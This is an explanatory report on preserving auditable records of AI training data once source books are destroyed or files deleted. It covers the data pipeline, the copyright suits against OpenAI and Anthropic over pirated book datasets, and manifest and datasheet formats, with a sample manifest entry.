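# Preserving auditable records of AI training data after the source materials are destroyed

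## What is destroyed, and what a later auditor needs to establish

Training data is the text, images and other material from which an AI model learns. For a large language model, which writes by predicting what comes next, it can run to trillions of words gathered from web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Authors who suspect that a company copied their books may later want to know what the data contained, as may privacy regulators and researchers trying to explain why a model behaves as it does. By then, the developer has often pulped the books or deleted the files, and some of the web pages have gone offline. Anyone investigating must then rely largely on records the developer made beforehand.

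A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. A *manifest* is a list of the items in a body of data, with an identifier, origin and date for each. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. The *source material* is the original item, such as a printed book or a web page, and the *processed corpus* is the cleaned and filtered data that the developer makes from it for training.

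### One book, from paper to weights

*Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a printed book becomes training data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued it in a copyright suit that authors brought against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic bought millions of print books, often second-hand. Its contractors stripped off the bindings, cut the pages to size, scanned them and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF of page images with machine-readable text, and Anthropic built its own catalogue of the titles.

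The paper takes with it whatever the scanner missed. While the book exists, anyone can fix a skipped or blurred page by opening it again; afterwards the only remedy is another copy of the same edition. A particular copy may also carry traces of its own history, such as a library stamp or a bookseller's sticker, and these survive only if they fell on a scanned surface. (The order mentions cover scans for softcover books and none for hardbacks.)

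The next step is optical character recognition (OCR), in which software turns page images into text. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports an audit of 4,062 PDFs of scanned books, of which 1,220 already had a clean text layer and 2,302 needed OCR. Once the text exists, a developer can delete the page images, but an auditor then has no means of telling a software error from what the author wrote. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Harvard Library's collection of about a million scanned volumes. Two programs that score OCR quality gave almost the same average, about 88, but differed by ten points on books from the 18th and 20th centuries, and the team could not fully explain why. The paper acknowledges that such scores are hard to check without the original scans.

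Then the developer cleans the text. In *Institutional Books — Enriched Text*, Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) report that cleaning 983,003 Harvard volumes removed 272.6 million lines of running headers and footers, 433.7 million page numbers and nearly two million duplicate pages. It also removed some of the books' content. In *The American ready reckoner*, a book of multiplication tables, the software misclassified table entries as page numbers and deleted 8.7 of them per page. The Harvard team still publishes the uncleaned text and sets title and copyright pages apart without deleting them, but it notes that many other pipelines flatten or discard such material. Once the title page, copyright page and running headers are gone, the text no longer includes the book's title, and only a surviving link to a catalogue entry identifies it reliably.

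Filtering and deduplication (the removal of repeated text) discard far more. The best public figures are for web pages and come from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model whose developers release their data. They began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language left about 38.7 billion, and removing exact copies left 12.8 billion. The developers then kept only the most recently collected document from each group of near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. They also cut repeated passages from the remaining documents, removing 14% of the text, so a document that was kept can have pieces missing. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents. If a developer keeps only that last set, nobody can tell whether a missing page failed the spam filter, was dropped as a near-copy or was never collected.

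An auditor usually cannot work out what happened to a given book from the published rules, because the result also depends on the order of processing. *PUFFER* (2026) describes a deduplication system that took in about 2.5 billion documents in 100 instalments, comparing each with everything before it. The system removed roughly 2% of the first instalment and about 40% of the last ones, so the same document might survive in an early instalment and be removed from a late one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that its developers accept some false matches for speed and sometimes remove documents without running the full comparison. Only a log of individual decisions would show whether a particular book was kept or removed.

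The surviving text becomes *tokens*, short runs of characters that each have a number in a fixed dictionary. Cargnelutti and colleagues got between 248 and 311 billion tokens from the same books, depending on the dictionary. According to the court, Anthropic also cut some words to their stems at this step ("studying" to "study"), which nobody can reliably undo. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)*, a guide to loading Olmo data into a training program, describes the resulting files as raw streams of numbers with no header, and a manifest that lists files, not works. Without the dictionary, a person who has such a file has only a list of integers, not readable text.

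Training consumes the tokens in batches. The simplest method described in OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading* joins all the documents end to end and cuts the result into equal lengths. The opening of a novel can end up in one training example and its ending in another, next to part of an unrelated web page. Developers typically shuffle the examples with a random-number generator whose output is repeatable. In the MaxText pipeline, the generator's starting number (the seed), the portion of the data and the step number determine the item at any step. A record of the order can therefore be very small, provided that the data and code survive with it. Without the seed, a developer may still have every token but be unable to tell when the model was trained on the novel. Even open developers don't always release an exact record; the training mixes released with *Olmo 3* are reconstructions of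 what the actual runs sampled.

Finally, the weights hold traces of the text but no list of titles. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned (given further training) in six stages kept an internal signal of the order in which it was trained on the material. This signal distinguishes the stages but not individual books. Checkpoints saved during training give a finer view, because an investigator can compare the model before and after a stretch of data. But they take up a lot of storage, and a developer that keeps only the final one loses the comparison.

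### Why the originals go

Paper originals are destroyed mainly to save money. Microform's *Non-Destructive and Destructive Book Scanning*, a scanning firm's description of its services, lists speed and lower cost as the advantages of removing the binding. Those advantages grow with the volume of books. Saueurs's *Project Panama* reports that Anthropic sought a contractor to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months.

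Storage cost is also a reason to destroy paper, but a much weaker reason to delete scans. HathiTrust, a shared digital library of scanned books, lists 17.6 million volumes in 791 terabytes, or about 45 megabytes each. It puts the same volumes on paper at 209 miles of shelving and 14,337 tons. At those rates, two million books would fill about 24 miles of shelving, while their scans would take about 90 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard drives before backups. Plain text is smaller still. The 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents behind *Olmo 3* take up 36.5 terabytes. A developer that deletes its scans or corpus to save space saves little compared with what it spent to get them.

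Copyright law gives developers a stronger motive to destroy source materials. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held that scanning the purchased books was fair use partly because each digital copy replaced a paper one, so the number of copies did not grow. A developer that wants to rely on this reasoning therefore has an incentive to destroy the paper books. The incentive to delete pirated files is greater, because the same court refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping them as a permanent library. But deletion also carries legal risk. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported that a magistrate judge in New York thought OpenAI's deletion of two datasets of pirated books could be evidence of wilful infringement.

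Companies are sometimes legally required to delete data. Andrews notes in *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion* that US copyright law lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, and that Anthropic's proposed settlement required it to delete the files from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from them. In a privacy case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, required the home-camera company Ring to delete face recordings that it had used to train algorithms without consent. Edward Lee, a law professor whom Andrews interviewed, warned that quick deletion could make it harder for authors to prove that a company had used their work.

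Web pages can disappear without anyone intending to destroy evidence. When the HathiTrust Research Center, which supported computer analysis of scanned books, ended its services on September 30, 2026, it warned visitors that some links on its page would stop working. If a manifest lists only a web address, a closure like this can leave an auditor with no text to inspect.

### Five questions about the same data

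"What was in the training data?" can mean at least five different things, and a record that lets an auditor answer it in one sense may be useless for answering it in another.

*Inclusion* is the question of whether the developer trained on item X. One surviving batch containing a passage from a novel shows that the developer trained on that passage. That batch can't confirm the developer's claim that it never used a different novel, because that novel could be in any of the other batches.

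That second problem is *exclusion*, or whether the developer left X out. It matters for safety testing because a test score means little if the model trained on the test questions. A manifest can show that a web page is absent from the corpus without showing that its text is absent. If the developer kept one document from each group of near-copies, as the Olmo developers did, almost the same text may be present under another address.

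*Completeness* means that the list covers everything. An auditor can confirm that every listed file matches its hash and still not know about an unlisted folder used in the same training run. Any claim that something was excluded from training therefore depends on the list being complete. Lists can also include items for which no file exists. Cargnelutti and colleagues found 1,075,899 Harvard volumes in Google's listing but could retrieve only 1,004,977. They suspect that some of the missing volumes had catalogue entries but no scans.

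An auditor needs to establish *lawful acquisition* for the particular copy used in training. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had five pirated copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd* and also bought and scanned a print copy. An invoice proves the purchase but does not show that the scan was used in training. Most of the scanned books probably were not, since each data mix that drew on them used just a fraction. A manifest of titles would not distinguish the purchased copy from the pirated ones, because they have the same title. If deduplication removed either the purchased copy or the pirated ones, only a log of that step could show which remained.

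Establishing *causation* means determining whether a training item produced a given behaviour. *This data is from 13B-en training*, a note accompanying a public set of files, documents the exact shuffled order in which a language model was trained on its examples, but the dataset is stored on a computing cluster. With both, a researcher could look up what the model was trained on shortly before its behaviour changed. The order files alone contain only index numbers. Even the full text would only be a starting point, because it would not show what effect training on it had.

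### Who asks, and what they can see

A regulator usually starts with documents that the law requires a developer to write, and can demand more where a statute allows it. It seldom reads the corpus itself, so it depends heavily on the developer's filings being complete. It may also order deletion, as the FTC did with Ring.

Courts get closer to the data through discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial. In the Anthropic case, the authors' expert could count the copies of each book in the pirated collections, but access was still contested. Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixes, then took it back, and told the authors that it could not count all its copying. The US District Court for the Northern District of California held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic. Establishing inclusion and acquisition was enough for that dispute.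 Nobody had to trace an output to a book, because the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their work.

A safety evaluator is an outside research group or public institute that tests models for dangerous behaviour. It normally works by agreement with the developer, which lets it query the model and perhaps read some internal documents. Developers less often give access to the training corpus, and an evaluator without legal powers cannot compel them to. Yet evaluators are often the ones who ask whether the training data caused a behaviour, and to answer that they need the text, because titles and hashes are of little use.

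## Two court cases over destroyed books and deleted datasets

OpenAI and Anthropic both downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, and authors sued both companies for it. OpenAI had deleted its files before the authors sued, but Anthropic still had its files and a catalogue describing them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion about a year after the authors sued, while the authors suing OpenAI spent twenty months arguing over why the files no longer existed. Which records survived largely determined what each group of authors could prove, though it doesn't fully explain the different outcomes because the cases differ in other ways too.

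### OpenAI's Books1 and Books2

Sidney Stein is the federal judge in New York who oversees the combined copyright cases against OpenAI. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from LibGen in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from the books, Books1 and Books2, and trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. The authors suing OpenAI learned of the deletion in March 2024, when the company's lawyers wrote that it had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and later deleted them "due to their non-use".

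The plaintiffs give a different account in a brief to the court. Class Plaintiffs (2025) allege that OpenAI staff called the datasets LibGen1 and LibGen2, that OpenAI has never deleted any other training dataset, and that these two were still in use when OpenAI deleted them. A dated log of which training runs read which datasets would show whether they were still in use.

The reason for the deletion matters because it could help show wilful infringement, for which a court can award up to $150,000 per book. In January 2025 a company witness testified that lawyers had taken part in the decision, and OpenAI then invoked attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. In June it tried to withdraw the letters that mentioned non-use and replace them with versions that did not. By the end of July it was telling the authors that all its reasons for the deletion were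 privileged.

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in these cases, ruled that OpenAI had forfeited the privilege. She found that OpenAI had disclosed one reason while withholding the rest, had kept changing its position, and had put its good faith in issue by denying wilful infringement. Stein set her ruling aside on February 6, 2026. He reasoned that OpenAI had revealed no legal advice by mentioning "non-use." He called some of its later wording "inartful" but found its claim of privilege consistent. He also reasoned that merely denying wilfulness does not amount to claiming good faith, and OpenAI had promised not to argue at trial that it believed its conduct was lawful.

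The authors have some of the internal discussion. *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over messages about deleting the LibGen material because most of the disputed documents did not qualify as legal advice. The legal advice behind a deletion may still stay secret permanently. A plain deletion record giving the date, the files and the person who approved it would be more useful to an auditor, and under Stein's reasoning those facts would probably fall outside the privilege.

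### The duty to keep evidence

*Spoliation* is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a legal duty to keep. In US federal courts, the duty begins when someone sues, or earlier if the party should reasonably expect a lawsuit. The federal appeals court that covers New York recognised this earlier starting point in *Kronisch v. United States* (1998). When the duty begins therefore depends on what the developer knew at the time, which it often won't disclose.

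OpenAI stresses that it deleted the datasets before anyone had sued, but the authors call the deletion spoliation and stress that OpenAI consulted outside litigation lawyers first. Wang was not persuaded that deleting data amid "substantial legal uncertainty" was enough to override the privilege on the ground of fraud, and Stein agreed with her decision not to override it. That ruling concerned access to lawyers' messages and left open whether OpenAI had breached a duty to preserve the books.

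Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic data. It applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the data, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and further discovery cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than needed to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. Harsher penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard. With that finding, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavourable, or may decide the whole case against the party that lost it.

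The rule does not cover paper. Pulped books fall under older, court-made law, and some federal courts have allowed juries to infer that lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it, even if that party was only negligent. A developer that carelessly destroys relevant books after authors threaten to sue could therefore face a harsher penalty than one that carelessly deletes the scans.

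### The recovered versions

Rule 37(e) applies only to data that nobody can restore. According to a footnote in Stein's decision, OpenAI eventually recovered versions of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who contend that these versions are incomplete. The authors could seek sanctions for any missing part, but if the recovered data is complete, they have lost little that a court could remedy.

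Both sides could be sincere about this. According to Class Plaintiffs, OpenAI had many versions of the LibGen data and trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on different ones. A recovered folder could therefore match one version exactly and still lack books from another. Public information allows only a crude check. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists Books1 at 12 billion tokens and Books2 at 55 billion, so a much smaller recovered dataset would be missing something. But a dataset of the right size could still contain the wrong books, and the GPT-3 figures don't show what went into GPT-3.5.

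A manifest of each dataset version, made when OpenAI finished assembling that version, would have settled the dispute. The manifest would have needed to list every file with its hash, and a training log would have needed to record which version each run used. An expert could then have hashed the recovered files, compared the hashes with the manifest and reported which files were missing or altered. At about 100 bytes per entry, a manifest of a million books would be about 100 megabytes. OpenAI would have had to store it separately so that deleting the datasets did not delete the manifest too. A list compiled in 2024 from the recovered files could not replace it, because that list would cover only the files that had survived.

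### Data that exists but that only the developer can search

News publishers suing OpenAI face a different obstacle. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the New York Times, the New York Daily News and 15 other media organisations asked the court on July 9, 2026 to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accuses the company of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. A passage quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026) alleges that OpenAI hid this ability for two years, until its corporate witness, Vincent Monaco, testified a second time. The public version blacks out what he admitted, so outsiders cannot judge the most important part of the accusation.

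The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They want OpenAI to pay the legal fees they spent getting the evidence, among other penalties. A company spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were invading users' privacy, O'Brien and Noveck (2026) reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. In its formal opposition, filed on August 14, OpenAI argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and built their request on routine discovery practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The motion was still undecided at that point. Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions in March, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York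 Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

If the publishers are right, they could not get the searches they asked for even though OpenAI kept the training data. An auditor who depends on the developer's search tools also depends on the developer to describe them accurately. A manifest of web addresses would reduce that dependence because a publisher could look for its own pages in it. Finding copies on other sites would still require searching the text, perhaps in a supervised inspection.

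### The books Anthropic bought and destroyed

Anthropic began buying books in 2024, after years of relying on pirated ones. It hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to a few major publishers about licences but let those conversations lapse. He then bought printed copies in bulk from distributors and retailers for contractors to scan and discard.

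Copyright owners normally control copying, and a scan is a copy. In the June 2025 fair use ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California nevertheless found Anthropic's scanning of purchased books lawful. Anthropic had paid for each book and was free to keep or dispose of it, and each scan replaced the print copy without adding another. The digital copy saved space and was searchable, and there was no evidence that Anthropic had shared it outside the company. Judge William Alsup thought Anthropic's case for changing the format was stronger than earlier cases in which courts had accepted copying, or suggested they might, even though the number of copies rose by at least one.

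So the ruling does not require books to be destroyed for scanning to be lawful. In the Google Books case, for instance, Google scanned books it had borrowed from libraries.

Destroying the books also makes the defence harder to prove. The defence depends on the developer having bought a copy of each book, scanned it without adding or removing anything, and destroyed it. Nobody disputed those facts in Anthropic's case. If someone disputed them in a later case, the court could not examine the destroyed books and would have to rely on invoices, the scanning contractor's log and a record of destruction. Those documents would have to identify individual books, because an invoice for a pallet of used paperbacks cannot prove that a developer owned a particular novel.

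### Matching pirated files to their owners

Anthropic's pirated books came from three collections. A co-founder downloaded 196,640 books from Books3 in early 2021, then at least five million from LibGen that June. In July 2022 the company took about two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), after comparing catalogues to skip books it already had from LibGen. Three authors sued on behalf of everyone who owned the rights to such books. To proceed as a group, they had to show that they could identify the books and their owners without millions of separate investigations.

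The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025) accepted the plaintiffs' method for identifying the copyright owners of books in LibGen and PiLiMi. Anthropic had downloaded a separate catalogue for each. Each row of the LibGen catalogue listed one book's title, author, publisher, year and ISBN, which identifies a particular edition, along with an MD5 hash of the file. An expert can compute the MD5 hash of a file on Anthropic's servers and find the matching row. The ISBN in that row leads to a copyright registration, which lists the owner. The court limited the class to books registered within five years of publication, because US law presumes that the facts in those registrations are true.

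The catalogue is the weakest part of the evidence. A matching hash shows that Anthropic has the file listed in a catalogue row, but the row may give the wrong title. Anthropic's expert found some files that contained a different book from the one listed. LibGen users had reported 13,733 errors over several years, from which the court inferred an error rate below one percent. Reported errors give only a minimum, because they leave out any that nobody noticed or reported. Anthropic's expert declined to estimate the rate himself, and the court held this against Anthropic because the company had all the files.

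The authors' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed checking the text as well. His program splits a known book into sentences, drops those shorter than ten words and hashes the rest. It does the same to an unknown file and compares the two sets. If the matches are spread evenly through the unknown file, it is probably the same book. If they are bunched together, it may be another book that quotes the first. A person reviews the doubtful cases. Anthropic's expert suggested improvements but found no case in which the method had identified a book that Anthropic lacked. The method needs the text of the pirated file, so it can't be used after the files are deleted unless someone has saved the sentence hashes.

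The court refused to let the copyright owners of books in Books3 sue as a group. Anthropic had not downloaded a catalogue with the dataset, so the only descriptions were the filenames. The better ones gave a title and an author, which can still fit several editions with separate copyrights. Others were private shorthand, such as "math" for a book called *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise*. In addition, 1,284 files were empty and about 3,750 held only part of a book. Alsup thought that a faster way of identifying the books might exist, but the plaintiffs had not offered a convincing one. *To Be A Friend Is Fatal*, by Kirk Wallace Johnson, who had helped bring the lawsuit, was left out because Anthropic's only pirated copy of it was in Books3.

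This outcome gives a developer that expects to be sued little reason to keep a better manifest than the law requires. Anthropic's good catalogues helped expose it to claims over hundreds of thousands of books, and Alsup thought the authors could present the LibGen catalogue to a jury as Anthropic's admission of what it had copied. The company avoided a group claim where its records were bad.

### What the settlement destroys and what it leaves

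Anthropic settled before trial. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued on July 20, 2026, covers 482,460 works and estimates a payment of about $3,000 for each. The parties first had to agree on a list of those works. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) specifies the title, author, publisher, ISBN or Amazon equivalent, and copyright registration number for each entry. It does not require hashes, although Alsup had earlier invited the authors to include them. Once the files are gone, the list can show that a book was in the pirated collections but cannot identify the file. The list omits millions of other files because they were duplicates or did not qualify for payment.

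The agreement gives Anthropic 30 days from final judgment to destroy the LibGen and PiLiMi files and their copies. Anthropic keeps its scans of purchased books. The destruction clause does not mention Books3. One objector wanted the court to order AI models deleted too, but the court replied that this went beyond the settlement.

The agreement does not require Anthropic to destroy anything it has a separate legal duty to preserve. Owners of 1,802 works validly opted out by the opt-out deadline, and people whose books are not on the list keep their claims. If some of them sue, Anthropic may have to keep the relevant files as evidence, so the agreement's destruction deadline does not establish that every file is gone.

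Anthropic must also certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has destroyed the files. The clause does not provide for an outside inspector or a list of what was deleted. A false certification would be risky because the court kept the power to enforce the settlement, but the certification cannot prove that no backup or forgotten working copy survives.

In the agreement, Anthropic also makes the broader claim that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any commercially released model. The approval order repeats this claim and attributes it to Anthropic. The fair use ruling found that Anthropic had trained several models on portions of both collections, but both statements can be true if none of those models was commercially released. Anthropic's claim does not cover Books3, and it conflicts with the common description of the case, used by O'Brien and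 Noveck among others, as a settlement over training Claude on pirated books.

To check the statement after the files are gone, an auditor would need a complete manifest of the training data for every model Anthropic has sold, with each book traced to its original file by hash. The auditor could compare those hashes with the MD5 values in the LibGen and PiLiMi catalogues, which circulated publicly and do not depend on Anthropic. One match would disprove the statement. Finding no matches would support it only if the manifest was complete and Anthropic had recorded the hashes before any dispute arose.

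An auditor could not use titles alone to tell the pirated copies from the ones Anthropic later bought. Comparing text might help, since a pirated e-book and a scanned paperback usually contain different small errors. But cleaning removes some of those errors, and the auditor would need samples of the pirated text. The obvious place to start would be the spreadsheet of data mixes that Anthropic gave the authors and then took back. The settlement could have made this much easier by requiring Anthropic to deposit hashes of the pirated files, and of sentences within them, before it destroyed anything.

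### Punished for keeping, punished for deleting

A developer might complain that it faces legal trouble whether it keeps pirated books or deletes them. The court faulted Anthropic for keeping its copies, while authors accused OpenAI of destroying evidence by deleting its own. A company that discovers pirated files before anyone sues has no judge to ask for permission, so it must decide whether to keep them or delete something that a future opponent will want.

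The dispute over ChatGPT logs adds to the complaint, though those logs record the model's output and not its training data. Wang at first refused the publishers' request that OpenAI preserve all of them. On May 13, 2025, she ordered the company to set aside every log that it would otherwise delete (Wang, 2025, *Order*). Three days later, she denied its request to reconsider in a second *Order* (Wang, 2025). Stein left the instruction in place that June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). OpenAI therefore kept conversations that some users wanted deleted, and it then had to defend itself against the accusation that it had deleted others.

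The duty not to pirate books and the duty to preserve evidence apply to different conduct. Anthropic's liability came from copying the books without paying, and the court held it responsible for every pirated copy, whether or not it used that copy in training. Deleting the files later would not have undone the copying. A duty to preserve the files as evidence also does not permit a company to keep using them. A developer can cut off its engineers' access, leave one copy with its lawyers or a third party, and wait for a court to decide what happens to it. The settlement likewise puts the list of works first, then the judgment, then the destruction of the files. Rule 37(e) also reserves its harshest penalties for people who meant to deprive their opponents of evidence, which protects a company that deletes old data in good faith from those penalties.

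The reply is convincing once a lawsuit is in sight, but weaker before then, when keeping even a sealed copy of a pirated library carries some legal risk and no court has approved it. A manifest with hashes would reduce this problem, because it contains none of the books' text and a developer could keep it after deleting the files. An auditor could use it to answer many questions about which books were included and how they were acquired. It would not replace the books as evidence, and opponents could use it against the developer, as happened with Anthropic's catalogues.

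## Datasheets, manifests and source lists

Most written records of training data describe a dataset as a whole without listing the books or pages in it. A source list only names the datasets, websites or vendors that a developer drew on. A datasheet adds several pages of prose about each dataset, and a machine-readable description puts some of the same facts into fixed fields that software can search. A manifest lists individual items, so it could have settled the dispute over OpenAI's recovered book datasets when the other records could not.

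### Describing a whole dataset

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the datasheet from electronics, where each component comes with a document giving its operating characteristics and test results. They wanted dataset makers to answer a long list of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and how they will maintain it. Several questions matter if the originals later disappear, including whether the makers saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version. If a dataset links to outside material, the questions also cover whether anyone guarantees that it will stay online and unchanged, and whether an archival copy exists.

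An auditor could have learned from an accurate datasheet for Anthropic's scanned books that the company bought the books, discarded the paper and kept the PDFs, but not whether a particular novel was among them. Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance and do not prove what a dataset contains. They also wanted people to write datasheets by hand so that they would think about what they were collecting, but nobody can write an entry by hand for each of several million books.

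Croissant is a format for describing datasets to software. *Croissant* (2024) explains that the format builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their content to search engines. MLCommons (2026), the industry consortium behind the format, reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions. Under MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), each description must give the dataset's name, licence, creator, publication date and files, among other things. A hash for each file is optional, though the specification strongly recommends one for versioned datasets. The latest version of the specification, 1.1, also lets the writer record where a dataset, file or single value came from, what process produced it and who was responsible.

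A file's hash may cover thousands of items. In the specification's opening example, an image dataset called PASS, one hash covers a whole archive of photographs. If the archive were lost, someone who had one of the photographs could not check it against that hash without every other file in the archive. They could still check it against a separate table that lists the image filenames, because each filename in PASS is itself a hash. If a dataset has no such table, nobody can check an individual item.

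The same example shows that a field can be filled in without being accurate or complete. Its two file hashes are labelled SHA-256, but each has only 32 characters, and a SHA-256 hash written in hexadecimal has 64. They may be MD5 hashes, which have 32, or someone may have shortened them for display.

A *bill of materials* is an inventory of the components in a piece of software. Companies use it to trace security flaws and licences, and the two main standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI as well. SPDX suggests listing each dataset's name, version, source and licence. Its *Dataset* profile calls for both the licence that the dataset's makers declared and the one that the person compiling the bill concluded was correct. This helps an auditor distinguish the compiler's judgement from the information it was based on. But these bills usually name datasets without itemising their contents,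 so a developer could list "Books3" without naming any of the books in it.

### A manifest entry, field by field

The two entries below describe an imaginary book and an imaginary web page. They include the details that mattered in the disputes over OpenAI's and Anthropic's data, and the last column lists the audit questions each field helps answer.

| Field for a scanned book | Sample value | Audit question |
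|---|---|---|
| Serial number | BK-0417283 | Completeness |
| Title, author, publisher, year, ISBN | *Harbour Lights*, J. Example, Sample Press, 2009, 978-0-00-000000-2 | Inclusion, exclusion |
| Purchase | Invoice 88213, line 41; used copy; 3 May 2024 | Lawful acquisition |
| Scan | Contractor B, batch 611, book 38 of 400; 19 June 2024; 312 pages | Lawful acquisition, completeness |
| Hash of the PDF | 64 characters | Inclusion, lawful acquisition |
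| Fate of the paper copy | Pulped 21 June 2024, certificate 5520 | Lawful acquisition |
| Text | OCR and cleaning software versions; hashes before and after cleaning | Inclusion, exclusion |
| Filtering decision | Kept; replaces duplicate BK-0093316 | Inclusion, exclusion, lawful acquisition |
| Use in training | Corpus version 7, run 12; 27 training examples, the first at step 48,210 | Inclusion, causation |

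| Field for a web page | Sample value | Audit question |
|---|---|---|
| Address | bakery.example/rye-loaf | Inclusion, exclusion |
| Time of download | 14 March 2026, 09:21:07 UTC | Inclusion, lawful acquisition |
| Place in the crawl | Crawl 31, file 5,118, record 20,764 | Completeness |
| Server's response | Success, after one redirect | Inclusion |
| Permissions at that moment | Saved copy of the site's rules for crawlers; no licence stated | Lawful acquisition |
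| Hash of the page as received | 64 characters | Inclusion |
| Text | Extraction software version; hash of the extracted text | Inclusion, exclusion |
| Near-copies | Kept in place of 13 other addresses, listed separately | Exclusion |
| Use in training | Corpus version 7, run 12; one training example, at step 7,902 | Inclusion, causation |

An auditor can establish that a book was lawfully acquired by tracing the particular copy from the invoice to the scan to the text. A web page has no invoice, and the owner may change the site's rules the day after the download, so the developer has to save the rules along with the page.

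A matching hash is good evidence that a document was in the training data. If no hash matches, that is only weak evidence that the document was left out, because a copy that differs by one character has a different hash. To show that it was left out, an auditor would also search by title or address, check the list of near-copies and, if possible, compare the text.

Researchers judge whether a manifest is complete mostly by checking that its entries are consistent with each other and with other records. A gap in the serial numbers suggests that someone deleted an entry. If the contractor's log shows 400 books in a batch and the manifest lists 391, the nine missing books need an explanation. If a training run used more tokens than the listed items contain, even allowing for repeated passes, something is missing from the list. A researcher studying what caused a model's behavior can use the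 manifest only to decide where to look.

A full entry might take about a kilobyte, so entries for two million books would take about two gigabytes, compared with roughly 90 terabytes for the scans. Entries for web pages would take more storage because an auditor also needs entries for the pages the developer discarded. The Olmo developers started with 252.6 billion web documents, so full entries for all of them would take about 250 terabytes, several times as much as the deduplicated text. A shorter entry of 40 bytes, with a hash, a date and a code for the reason for removal, would reduce the total to about ten terabytes.

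Developers could use an existing file format for this. One example in the MLCommons specification describes a file by its address, the crawl that fetched it, when the crawl ended and the organisation responsible.

### How accurate existing records are

In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. They found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time. They could measure the errors only because the original papers and repositories still existed to compare with the listed licences.

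More recent audits have concentrated on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models and datasets. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025 and found that only 7.1% named a training dataset in the field meant for it. The paper also checked 1,015 datasets labelled with licences that allow almost any use, such as MIT, and found the full licence text in only 36.

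Labels also change as people reuse data. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that used the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no stated licence. Licences that require people to share derived work on the same terms survived to the application in 4.7% of cases. One of their examples is Books3, a dataset of pirated books that circulated under an MIT label, which implied that anyone could use it. If a dataset's original page vanishes, a copied label like this may be the only statement about its rights that an auditor can find.

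Bills of materials have similar gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate CycloneDX bills for 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool gave the bills an average completeness score of 54 out of 100. All of them had the fields that the format requires, but only 39.35% named any dataset. Nearly every bill had a description, though just 211 descriptions (0.22%) went beyond placeholder text. Eleven fields, including the one for training information, were empty in every bill. It seems more likely that the tool failed to extract this information than that every publisher left it out.

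Popular datasets are better documented. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of 7,433 dataset descriptions, in which 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. That is mildly reassuring for anyone studying open models, but it is little evidence about the private collections of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which these audits did not cover. The 2026 audits mostly count missing or altered information and rarely test whether a completed field is true, because that requires the data or an independent record of it.

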